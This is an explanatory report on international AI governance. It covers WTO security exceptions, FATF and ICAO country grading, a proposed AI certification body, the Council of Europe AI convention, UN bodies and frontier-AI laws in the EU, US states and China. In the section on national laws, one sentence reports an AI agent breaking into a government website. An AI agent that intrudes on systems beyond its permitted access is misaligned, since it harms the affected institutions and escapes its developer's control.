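WTO members can also escape their obligations by citing national security. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on goods, lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action concerns trade in nuclear materials or arms, or is taken during war or another emergency in international relations. It also allows measures that carry out a member's duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace, such as Security Council sanctions.

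The United States reads the phrase "it considers" as leaving the decision entirely to the government concerned. A panel disagreed in 2019, in a case Ukraine brought against Russian limits on goods crossing Russia. It held that panels could decide whether an emergency existed and whether the measures had a plausible connection to it. Russia passed that test because of its conflict with Ukraine. The United States failed it in 2022, when panels found no such emergency behind its tariffs on steel and aluminium. It appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. China's 2022 complaint about American export controls on AI chips never reached a panel.

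In the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), the Trump administration proposed that judges note a security claim without reviewing it. The Biden administration made a similar proposal in 2024 but emphasised that the injured state could seek "rebalancing" for its lost trade even if no rule had been broken. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether that remedy is still available. Without rebalancing, a member could shield any trade restriction from challenge by calling it a security measure. Naidu argues that, in practice, only powerful countries could bear the consequences of doing this.

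An AI treaty might require its members to stop selling advanced chips to any state that broke the treaty's limits on training. WTO rules generally forbid export bans and discrimination between members, so the penalty would need a legal justification. Parties to the AI treaty could accept such penalties in advance, but states outside it would not have agreed to them. A Security Council order would cover those states if no permanent member vetoed it. WTO members could also grant a waiver, as they did in 2003 to let countries in a certification scheme for rough diamonds refuse to trade them with countries outside it. But waivers in practice require consensus, so a target that belonged to the WTO could block one.

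That makes Article XXI the easiest justification for a chip ban, especially on the American reading. But the penalised state could use the same reading to justify cutting off minerals or other supplies in return, and a government that only wanted to hold back a competitor could claim to be enforcing AI safety. To prevent this, the AI treaty would need its own standard and body for judging breaches, and its members would have to promise not to impose the penalty until that body had ruled.

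The body would also have to work much faster than the WTO. Even on its official timetable, the WTO takes about 15 months to reach a final ruling when a case is appealed, and it then usually allows up to 15 more for compliance. The leader in Gan's example has at most a year to respond. An AI treaty would probably have to let members suspend chip sales on preliminary evidence, so it would also need a quick hearing afterwards and compensation if the accusation proved false.

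## Money laundering and aviation: grading national regulators from outside

A WTO case starts when one government complains about another's rules. In finance and aviation, international bodies instead examine countries regularly and grade how well each one regulates its companies. These bodies cannot punish a country that does badly, but banks and other governments can limit their dealings with it. A 2023 proposal would apply the same method to AI.

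### Financial standards without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime, and against the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other governments. No treaty created it, and its 40 recommendations are not legally binding. The FATF asks each country to make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify customers and report suspicious payments, and give supervisors the power to penalise banks that don't. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to these standards, most of them through regional bodies.

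In a "mutual evaluation", experts from other countries study a country's laws, interview its officials and bankers, and give it two sets of grades. The first covers technical compliance, or whether the country has the laws and institutions each recommendation calls for. The second covers effectiveness, measured by 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers and courts confiscate their assets. A country with an excellent statute that prosecutors never use would do well on technical compliance but badly on effectiveness.

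In June 2024 the FATF reported good technical compliance in India but had concerns about whether Kuwait's system produced results, according to Financial Institutions News (2024). In February 2026 the FATF (2026) added Kuwait to its grey list, the public list of countries under increased monitoring. Countries on the *grey list* (2026) have promised to fix their weaknesses by agreed deadlines. Assessors normally visit a country before it leaves the list, as they did in Algeria and Namibia before the FATF (2026) removed both in June 2026.

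A separate blacklist contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks all countries to take countermeasures against the first two and to apply extra checks to business with Myanmar. It does not ask for either measure for countries on the grey list.

National authorities pass the FATF's lists on to banks. On 30 October 2026 the FATF took Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off its grey list. The US Treasury's financial crimes office told American banks to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their procedures, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports. Monaco had been on the list since June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026).

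### What a listing costs

Grey-listing can make a country more expensive to deal with, even though it doesn't forbid any transactions. A foreign bank may have to check payments more closely and risks a fine at home if it misses something, so it may decide some customers are no longer worth keeping.

The cost of grey-listing is hard to measure because listed countries often have other problems that put investors off. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, tried to separate the effect of listing from the effect of those problems. Their main analysis covered 81 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, of which 28 had been on the grey list. They built 2,842 possible control variables from data on exchange rates, credit ratings, American interest rates and other influences on investment.

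An ordinary regression cannot handle so many variables reliably. Kida and Paetzold therefore used lasso, a machine learning method that chooses the coefficients β to minimise

(1/n) Σ(yᵢ − xᵢ′β)² + λ Σ|βⱼ|.

Here yᵢ is a country's capital inflow in a given quarter and xᵢ contains its control variables. The first term measures prediction error, and the second penalizes every nonzero coefficient. A larger λ forces more coefficients to zero, which drops their variables from the model.

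Kida and Paetzold ran lasso once to find variables that predict capital inflows and again to find variables that predict listing. They then ran an ordinary regression of inflows on listing, with every variable from either search as a control. The second search guards against dropping a variable that strongly predicts listing but only modestly affects inflows, since omitting it could bias the result.

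They estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4.6 to 10.5 percent. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, this would mean about $760 million less foreign capital each quarter. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans all fell.

The exact figure is uncertain. Kida and Paetzold counted the three quarters on either side of the announcement as part of the listing. The estimate fell to 4.8 percent when they counted one quarter and rose to 8.2 percent when they counted four. Only about 0.7 percent of their observations involved a listing. Lasso also cannot control for factors missing from the data, such as a banking scandal that both frightened investors and led to the listing.

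A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026, Inter-American Development Bank), estimated a smaller fall in inflows of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $130–260 million in the same example. The study tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from adjustments that banks had already made during the evaluation, which may explain part of the difference. Even this smaller effect is substantial for a list that imposes no restrictions.

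Lagarda and Verastegui also found that removal from the list reversed only 40 to 70 percent of the effect, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Governments therefore have a strong reason to avoid being listed but a weaker reason to reform once they are. Neither study measured whether listing reduces money laundering.

### Laws passed for show

Critics say the FATF encourages governments to pass laws to satisfy its assessors without doing much to enforce them. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2025 study by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance at real economic cost. A government can pass a law in months, but it takes years to train investigators and win convictions. In a 2022 review, the FATF found that about half of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for identifying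 the real owners of companies, but only about one in ten identified them effectively.

The FATF introduced its effectiveness grades in 2013 partly to deal with this problem. Its latest round of evaluations gives more weight to results, and it adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). The FATF also does not accept promises of reform indefinitely. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reported that a year later the FATF put Vietnam on notice for moving too slowly.

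Powerful countries have less to fear from the FATF's lists. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying company owners, but the FATF has never listed it. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their owners, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but its members, who decide by consensus, have not agreed to blacklist it. Listing puts the most pressure on countries that depend on foreign banks and have few ways to retaliate.

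### Auditing aviation regulators

Civil aviation regulation starts from a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, which sets standards for training pilots, maintaining aircraft and much else. A state must tell ICAO if its own rules differ from these standards. Other states must generally recognise its pilot licences and aircraft certificates, but only if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. The treaty therefore gives governments an agreed reason to turn away aircraft from a badly regulated country.

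ICAO audits national authorities and leaves the inspection of airlines to them. By January 2025 its programme had covered 187 states, according to ICAO. Auditors use a standard list of questions about eight elements of safety oversight. Five concern what a state has set up, including its laws, its aviation authority and its trained staff. The other three concern what the authority does in practice: issuing licences, inspecting those who hold them and resolving safety problems. The state's score is

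effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

The overall score can hide the difference between law and practice. Suppose 400 questions concern what a state has set up and 300 concern what it does. A state with 400 satisfactory answers in the first group and 90 in the second scores 70 percent. So does a state with 280 and 210, although its regulator does far more of the work. ICAO therefore also reports results for each element.

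Those results show a gap much like the one the FATF found. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* gives an average score of 68.67 percent for audits from 2022 to 2024. The lowest scores were for resolving safety problems (57.14 percent), continuing surveillance (63.07 percent) and qualified staff (63.21 percent). *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that ICAO recorded 2,862 new findings in 2025 and closed 985. ICAO has since trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether an authority uses its formal procedures in practice.

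The audits depend on cooperation from the states under review. ICAO postponed ten activities at states' request between 2022 and 2024, and there were seven more postponements in 2025. Some scores are so old that officials want to consider an expiry date for them.

If a state allows an airline or airport to operate below the minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" and send the details to all its members. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, so any further action is up to the members.

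### How the United States uses the standards

Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed foreign regulators itself. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes a team of inspectors and a lawyer who typically spend a week in the country and use a checklist based on ICAO's eight elements. A country is rated Category 1 if it meets the standards on all eight and Category 2 if it fails on any. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American services but cannot start new ones or enter new arrangements to sell seats on flights jointly with American carriers.

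The FAA grades countries, not individual airlines, so a careful airline can lose business because its regulator is weak. That gives the airline a reason to press its government for reform. Mexico lost its Category 1 rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after changing its aviation law and strengthening its regulator. Costa Rica was downgraded in 2019 and could keep existing flights but not add new ones, as the Flight Safety Foundation explained. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists both countries in Category 1 again, and Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2.

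The United States is the judge here, but other countries have agreed to this in advance. The Chicago Convention requires scheduled foreign airlines to get permission to enter a country's airspace. Many bilateral air agreements let either side restrict flights, usually after consultation, if the other does not maintain ICAO standards. This is much closer to accountability as Grant and Keohane define it than unilateral pressure is.

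A good regulator can still make a serious mistake. The FAA had scored well in ICAO's audit, yet it certified the Boeing 737 MAX with a flight-control system that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An audit of the FAA's general procedures could hardly have revealed this fault in one aircraft. After the second crash, China, the EU and many others grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. They were better protected because their regulators could act on their own judgement.

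### Certifying countries for AI

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would borrow from both systems. It would certify countries, and national regulators would supervise the companies. To be certified, a country would have to adopt the international standards in its own law and show that its regulator could reliably enforce them. Assessors could judge enforcement by its results, as the FATF does with its 11 outcomes.

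Trager and colleagues sketch one possible standard with three kinds of licence. The thresholds are examples and would change as technology improved.

| Licence | Threshold | What the regulator would require |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute | Details of data and hardware before training; tests for risks; controls on access and copying |
| AI company | A set amount of training compute | Good security, compliance with earlier rules and care in sharing models |
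| Data centre | More than 1,000 advanced chips | Records of chips bought; no service for unlicensed companies or projects; reports on customers who train frontier models |

The organisation could be part of the UN, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups. Trager and colleagues suggest that its board reserve some seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA's board does for countries advanced in nuclear technology, and also represent countries without frontier developers.

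Member states would enforce the standards through their own trade laws. They would ban imports of products that depend on AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting advanced chips and other key inputs to those countries. The organisation could make these bans a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Governments often hope that others will enforce an agreement so they don't have to, but under this rule enforcement would happen by default, and governments would have to act together to stop it.

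National regulators would also keep most technical secrets away from the international body. An inspector from a rival country would have no automatic right to examine a company's training methods. This should make the proposal easier for leading AI powers to accept than direct inspection by an international agency.

### An uncertified country

Suppose a country passes a law that meets every international standard, but its regulator has only six employees. A company there wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a data centre that has 20,000 advanced chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training will take about 72 days. A run at the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold would take only about 35 hours, so a regulator that relied on occasional visits could easily miss it.

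The company describes its training run to the regulator, which never checks the description against the data centre's records. The international assessors approve the law but refuse to certify the country. Members then block sales of the model and of foreign products made with it. If a carmaker in a certified country had used the model to write braking software, it would have to replace the software or lose access to member markets. Members would also stop selling chips to the uncertified country, although the 20,000 already there would keep working.

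Whether this changes the government's mind depends on how much of the world market the members control. Suppose the country's AI companies earn $3 billion a year in profits abroad and weak regulation saves them $1 billion. If members account for 60 percent of the foreign market, the import ban costs $1.8 billion and certification is worthwhile. If the largest member, with 30 percent of the market, leaves the scheme, the cost falls to $0.9 billion and the country does better by staying uncertified. The cost would also fall to $0.9 billion if all the members stayed but half the banned sales got through.

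Leaks of that size are quite possible with AI. An airport can refuse an aircraft, but customs officers cannot stop someone from downloading a model, and it may be hard to prove that an engineer used it to design a product. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say that export controls would have to evolve. The bans would also need a justification under trade law, such as the WTO's security exception.

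### Weak regulators and false assurance

Trager and colleagues propose that the organisation monitor companies at the request of governments that cannot afford a specialist regulator. Those governments would still have to impose penalties. This could help small countries much as ICAO's technical assistance does, and governments would find it harder to blame poor oversight on a lack of money.

It would not help with a government that wants weak enforcement. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) warns that certification fails when organisations obtain the certificate without putting its requirements into practice. The records of the FATF and ICAO suggest that this would be a common problem. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but those figures mostly measure laws and institutions.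 They also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers. Better aircraft and training contributed to that fall too, and ICAO's universal audits began only in 1999.

Certification would be least useful when a government itself broke the rules. The national regulator that protects company secrets from foreign inspectors could also hide a government project from international assessors who relied on its files. An optional register of advanced chips, which Trager and colleagues also suggest, would provide some independent evidence, as would foreign assessments modelled on the FAA's, if countries allowed them.

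### Military AI

The proposal excludes AI that a government builds under its own authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. Trager and colleagues proposed starting with civilian AI mainly because private companies led the field, governments were already discussing civilian rules, and arms control is usually slow. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with an estimated $3 billion from the US government. Civilian regulation might also produce monitoring methods that governments could later use for military systems.

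This is a sensible way to begin, but it leaves a large loophole. A government could take control of a company's most advanced project, call it military and remove it from the scheme while using the same chips and engineers. A certificate covering only commercial work would do little to reassure a rival that feared losing its military position.

Assessors would also struggle to grade the military rules that do exist. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because civilian AI laws often exempt them and governments often do not publish the separate rules that apply. When an outsider finds no published rule, they therefore cannot tell whether one exists. To close the loophole, governments would at least have to declare large military training runs and accept some way of checking those declarations, and they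 would resist both far more than an audit of a civilian regulator.

### If a leading AI power refuses

A small country that refused certification would lose many of its customers and its access to chips. The United States would be much harder to exclude, because its companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and supply many of its leading models. Other countries that cut off that trade might do more harm to themselves than to the United States. China would be more exposed to a ban on chip exports, but many of its models are available to download, and its home market is large enough to support major developers.

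Trager and colleagues recognise that if members had to enforce the trade bans to keep their own certificates, the departure of a key state could set off a chain of exits. The rule, which strengthens enforcement in normal times, could therefore make the system more fragile in a crisis. If each government could decide whether to impose the bans, the system would probably survive such a departure more easily but put less pressure on countries outside it.

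Alternatively, a small club of major players could set the first standards and use trade restrictions to draw others in, as Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. Allies would find it easier to share sensitive information and agree quickly, but countries left out of the negotiations would have less reason to see the standards as legitimate. A club that lacked either the United States or China could improve regulation among its members, but it would not settle the rivalry that makes both countries reluctant to slow down.

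No government has set up the proposed organisation, so the approach has not been tested directly for AI. Some later proposals rely less on grading national regulators. Scholefield and colleagues, whose review cites the 2023 plan, recommend a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models and of developers' security and governance. The network could also pause dangerous work. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has proposed a pact between the United States and China, the two countries whose refusal would most damage a certification scheme.

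## The Council of Europe's AI convention and the UN's AI bodies

Governments have concluded one binding treaty on AI, though nobody has set up an international organisation to certify AI regulators. The Council of Europe, a 46-member body separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, opened the treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature on 5 September 2024. It requires states to apply their existing human rights duties to AI. It does not limit training compute, license developers or provide for inspections, and it has not yet entered into force.

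### What the parties promise

The Council of Europe's AI convention (2024) covers AI systems from design to retirement. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to protect privacy, equality, democratic processes and other values when governments or companies use AI. A state can therefore keep its existing laws if it considers them good enough. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), even non-binding guidance can count as a measure.

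Some duties are more concrete. Parties must have procedures for assessing the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People must be able to complain about violations and, where appropriate, must be told that they are dealing with an AI system. Each party must also have an independent body with enough expertise and money to oversee compliance. An outsider could check fairly easily whether that body exists. Showing that a government's measures to promote reliable AI were not "appropriate" would be much harder, because the treaty leaves the choice of measures largely to the government.

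The convention's only clause on bans requires each party to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that carries out the assessment and bans nothing has met this duty.

### The choice over private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For other companies, a party must address the risks but can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change that declaration at any time. Under the Council of Europe's explanatory report, these measures can be voluntary, so a government could try to comply by relying on promises from its AI companies.

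Norway and the EU have chosen to apply the treaty's duties to companies, the EU mainly through its AI Act. Ukraine has chosen other measures but did not specify them in its declaration.

This choice was one of the most disputed points in the negotiations, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025). The study, written for the Global Public Policy Institute, draws on documents and seven interviews, mostly with people involved in the talks. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state exempted them. The United States had no general AI law and would accept binding rules only on government use, and Canada, Japan and Britain supported it. The American position largely prevailed, though the Commission secured the requirement that each state declare its choice.

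Hoxtell describes the result as an opt-in system that leaves companies out by default. That slightly understates states' duty under the convention, since a state that does not opt in must still address the risks its companies create. But if voluntary promises are enough to meet that duty, the practical difference may be small.

### Security, defence and research

The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to AI that protects their national security, although they must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions. The convention covers policing unless national security is at stake. Police using facial recognition to find shoplifters would have to follow its rules, while an intelligence agency using the same software might not. The convention gives no outside body the power to decide which uses qualify for the national security exemption.

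The Americans and Europeans swapped roles on this issue. Hoxtell found that American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly because that would make it harder for governments that abuse human rights to join. EU members regarded security as a national matter and had just excluded it from the AI Act, so the Commission had no mandate to include it. Civil society groups failed to stop the exemption but helped secure the wording on international law.

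Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore probably train a frontier model for months without the treaty applying. Once the company released the model, its design and development would in principle have to comply. The treaty does not specify whether a model used only by the developer's own staff is "available for use". This matters because a company could gain a great deal from its most capable model before releasing it.

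Parties must still exchange information, "as appropriate", about significant risks that arise in research. Civil society groups had asked for more, including impact assessments at the design stage, but officials feared that detailed rules would hold back innovation. Together, the exemptions cover most of what rival powers would want to check about each other's frontier AI.

### Reports without inspectors

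Each party must report within two years of joining, and "periodically" after that, on how it applies the convention to public bodies and companies. It does not have to report on exempt activities. The convention does not provide for teams of foreign experts like those that review climate reports, or for inspections like those of the IAEA.

The reports go to a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives. It can identify problems and make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. If two parties disagree, they must seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful method they both accept. Neither can take the other to a court or tribunal under the convention without the other's consent.

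The Conference can restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for seriously violating its basic principles, as the Council expelled Russia in 2022. The Conference has no similar power over a state that merely breaks the AI convention. Any party can leave with three months' notice.

The Conference could still become more useful than the treaty's text suggests. It must adopt its rules by consensus within a year after the treaty enters into force, and it decides what the reports must contain. If the first parties required figures on complaints and on the staff and budgets of oversight bodies, weak enforcement would be harder to hide. Hoxtell sees this as an opportunity but warns that demanding disclosure could discourage other states from joining.

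### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

When Albania signed on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories. They are the EU, 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The Council of Europe's treaty page lists the EU, which ratified on 15 May 2026, as the only party. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*) showed no other ratification as of 23 October.

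The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member state. Once the convention has these ratifications, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more states had ratified on 24 October 2026, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027, so no state could invoke it against another in December 2026.

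Britain, Norway, Switzerland and other European signatories could provide the ratifications the treaty still needs, but it would still have limited reach over leading AI developers. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under the Trump administration. China took no part in the negotiations. It could join only by invitation after the treaty entered into force, and any party could block the invitation.

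### From the treaty to a refused loan

Suppose a bank in an EU country uses AI to score loan applicants and rejects one. Article 14 of the convention requires parties to ensure that people have enough information to contest such a decision and can complain to an authority. The requirement covers AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and each state judges which systems those are.

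The EU carries out this duty mainly through its AI Act, which treats most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the applicant could demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The applicant could also complain to the authority that supervises AI products. *Obligations regarding other AI systems*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the authority takes complaints into account in its supervision. But a complaint does not guarantee that anyone will reconsider the loan. If the explanation revealed discrimination, the applicant would probably have to seek compensation in a national court under equality or data protection law.

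The EU has postponed its rules for this category of AI to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so someone refused a loan in 2026 probably cannot yet rely on the AI Act's right to an explanation. Older law provides part of this protection. In an Austrian case, a phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that data protection law entitled the customer to an explanation of how the system had used their data.

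Other states' ability to object depends on where the failure occurs, assuming the convention is in force.

| Failure | Who could object | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| EU law does not provide the remedy the convention requires | Any other party to the convention | Negotiation or a non-binding recommendation |
| An EU country fails to carry out the AI Act | The European Commission or another EU country | A binding ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, then fines if the country ignores it |
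| A country leaves a human rights violation without a remedy | The applicant, or any state bound by the European Convention on Human Rights | A binding judgment by the European Court of Human Rights |
| The bank ignores a valid request | The applicant | A complaint to the authority or a court case |

Norway could therefore take an EU country to the European Court of Human Rights, while Japan could only raise the matter in talks. Norway's case would rest on the older human rights convention, though Hoxtell expects judges to use the AI treaty as a guide in interpreting existing rights. Such cases between states are rare and usually arise from wars or other serious conflicts. The remedies are strongest among countries that already share a court, and the United States and China do not share one for this purpose.

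### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN's new AI bodies include both countries but impose no duties on them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Each year the panel summarises research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it. Its mandate excludes military AI, and the panel cannot demand records from companies or governments.

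The General Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting at which governments, companies and others discuss the panel's findings and their own experience. The Assembly set the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each meeting ends with a summary by the co-chairs, and nobody rates the participants or rules on their conduct.

A shared scientific assessment could still change what governments do. The state in Katzke and Futerman's example builds superintelligence because it thinks a rival is more likely to build one than it is to lose control of its own. If the panel's evidence persuaded the state that losing control was more likely, it would hold back. But the panel cannot find out whether the rival is secretly building such a system, so it could do little to calm the state's fears of the rival.

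In September 2026, speakers at the UN General Assembly called for restraint on AI. Their speeches create no legal duty to slow down, and an Assembly resolution on AI would normally be only a recommendation. Only the Security Council could make restraint binding, and the United States and China could each veto that.

### Companies report to the G7

The G7 countries collect information from AI developers directly. In October 2023 they agreed on the Hiroshima code, named after the summit that led to it. Under this voluntary code of conduct, organisations that develop advanced AI should test for risks, secure their models, report publicly on capabilities and limits, and share information about incidents.

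Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has run a reporting system for the code. Developers answer the same questionnaire about how they assess risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

The common questions make it easier to compare companies and spot vague answers. But the OECD does not inspect laboratories to check those answers, and a company that gives a poor answer, or none, faces no penalty. A government could use the reports to decide what to ask its own companies, but it would learn little from them about a rival state's secret project.

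### Starting broad and weak

Supporters of the Framework Convention can point to the ozone regime. Its first treaty, in 1985, set no binding cuts in CFCs but gave governments a forum in which they agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. The AI convention's preamble likewise allows for later agreements on specific problems. Supporters can also point to the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, which, like the AI convention, began with few parties and now has more than 75.

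Modest duties make it easier for countries with little experience of AI regulation to join. The Council of Europe has published a voluntary method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, and in June 2025 it trained about 100 participants from 30 countries to use it. The EU also gave up little by accepting a flexible treaty, because its companies have to follow the AI Act anyway. Hoxtell reports that EU negotiators considered looser wording necessary to attract countries outside Europe.

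The concessions may have achieved little, because the weaker duties on companies helped to secure an American signature but probably not a ratification. They will also be hard to reverse. An amendment to the convention takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so one party could block a stricter rule that all the others favour. The convention has no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds vote. States could instead write a separate protocol, but it would bind only those that ratified it.

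Some civil society groups objected that excluding companies would leave the treaty largely symbolic. Governments could also cite their membership in it as evidence that they already regulate AI internationally, which might weaken pressure for the stricter treaties that some researchers have drafted for frontier AI.

The case for starting with a weak treaty is more convincing for human rights than for restraint between AI powers. Courts and regulators can give general principles more substance over time, and Europe already has courts with the authority to do so. Rivals deciding whether to limit frontier AI would need precise limits and a way to detect cheating early. The Council of Europe began work on AI in 2019, and seven years later its treaty still needed four more ratifications to enter into force.

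## National AI laws without a shared treaty

While the Council of Europe's convention waits for ratifications, companies that train frontier AI already face binding rules in the EU, several American states and China. Each government wrote its rules mainly to protect its own public, and the information collected under them goes to its own officials, so foreign governments can still be left uninformed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company did not tell Australia for almost three months.

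### What developers owe, and to whom

The EU AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The company must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes the model poses "systemic risk". The company must also test such a model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

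These duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, as Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches* notes. Models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties in August 2026. It can demand records, test a model itself and order a developer to withdraw a model. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, but not these duties.

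California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage). According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards. A company must explain whether and how it manages these risks, and is then legally bound by its own commitments.

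Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. But the incident reports are exempt from public records law, and the office will publish only a yearly, anonymised summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

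New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, a requirement that starts in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). This requirement partly answers a criticism of California's SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the California law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

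China mainly regulates AI services offered to the public. Its 2022 rules cover algorithms that recommend content. Under its 2023 measures on generative AI, providers are responsible for what their systems produce and must pass a security assessment before launching certain services. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also polices political content. The 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so a laboratory's most advanced internal model can fall outside them.

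| Law | Main duties for frontier developers | Who receives the information | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | The Commission's AI Office; the public gets a summary of training data | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Office of Emergency Services; the public gets frameworks and model reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
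| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | State officials; the public gets frameworks | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | State officials; the public gets frameworks | Civil penalties |
| China's 2022 and 2023 measures | Security assessment, content controls, rules on training data | Cyberspace Administration of China | Orders to correct or suspend the service; fines under related laws |

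For a large company, the penalties in California and the EU differ enormously. Suppose a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue could save $5 million by skipping a test that its safety framework promises. A $1 million fine in California would not deter it even if the state were certain to find out. In the EU the fine could reach $900 million, so under the first section's model, a detection chance of about 0.6 percent would be enough to deter it. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and bad publicity would add to the deterrent in California, but neither factor is large enough to close the gap.

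### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. CGTN (2026) reported in June that President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary framework for developers to share advanced models with the government. Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety group Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order but said the government needed the power to block dangerous releases.

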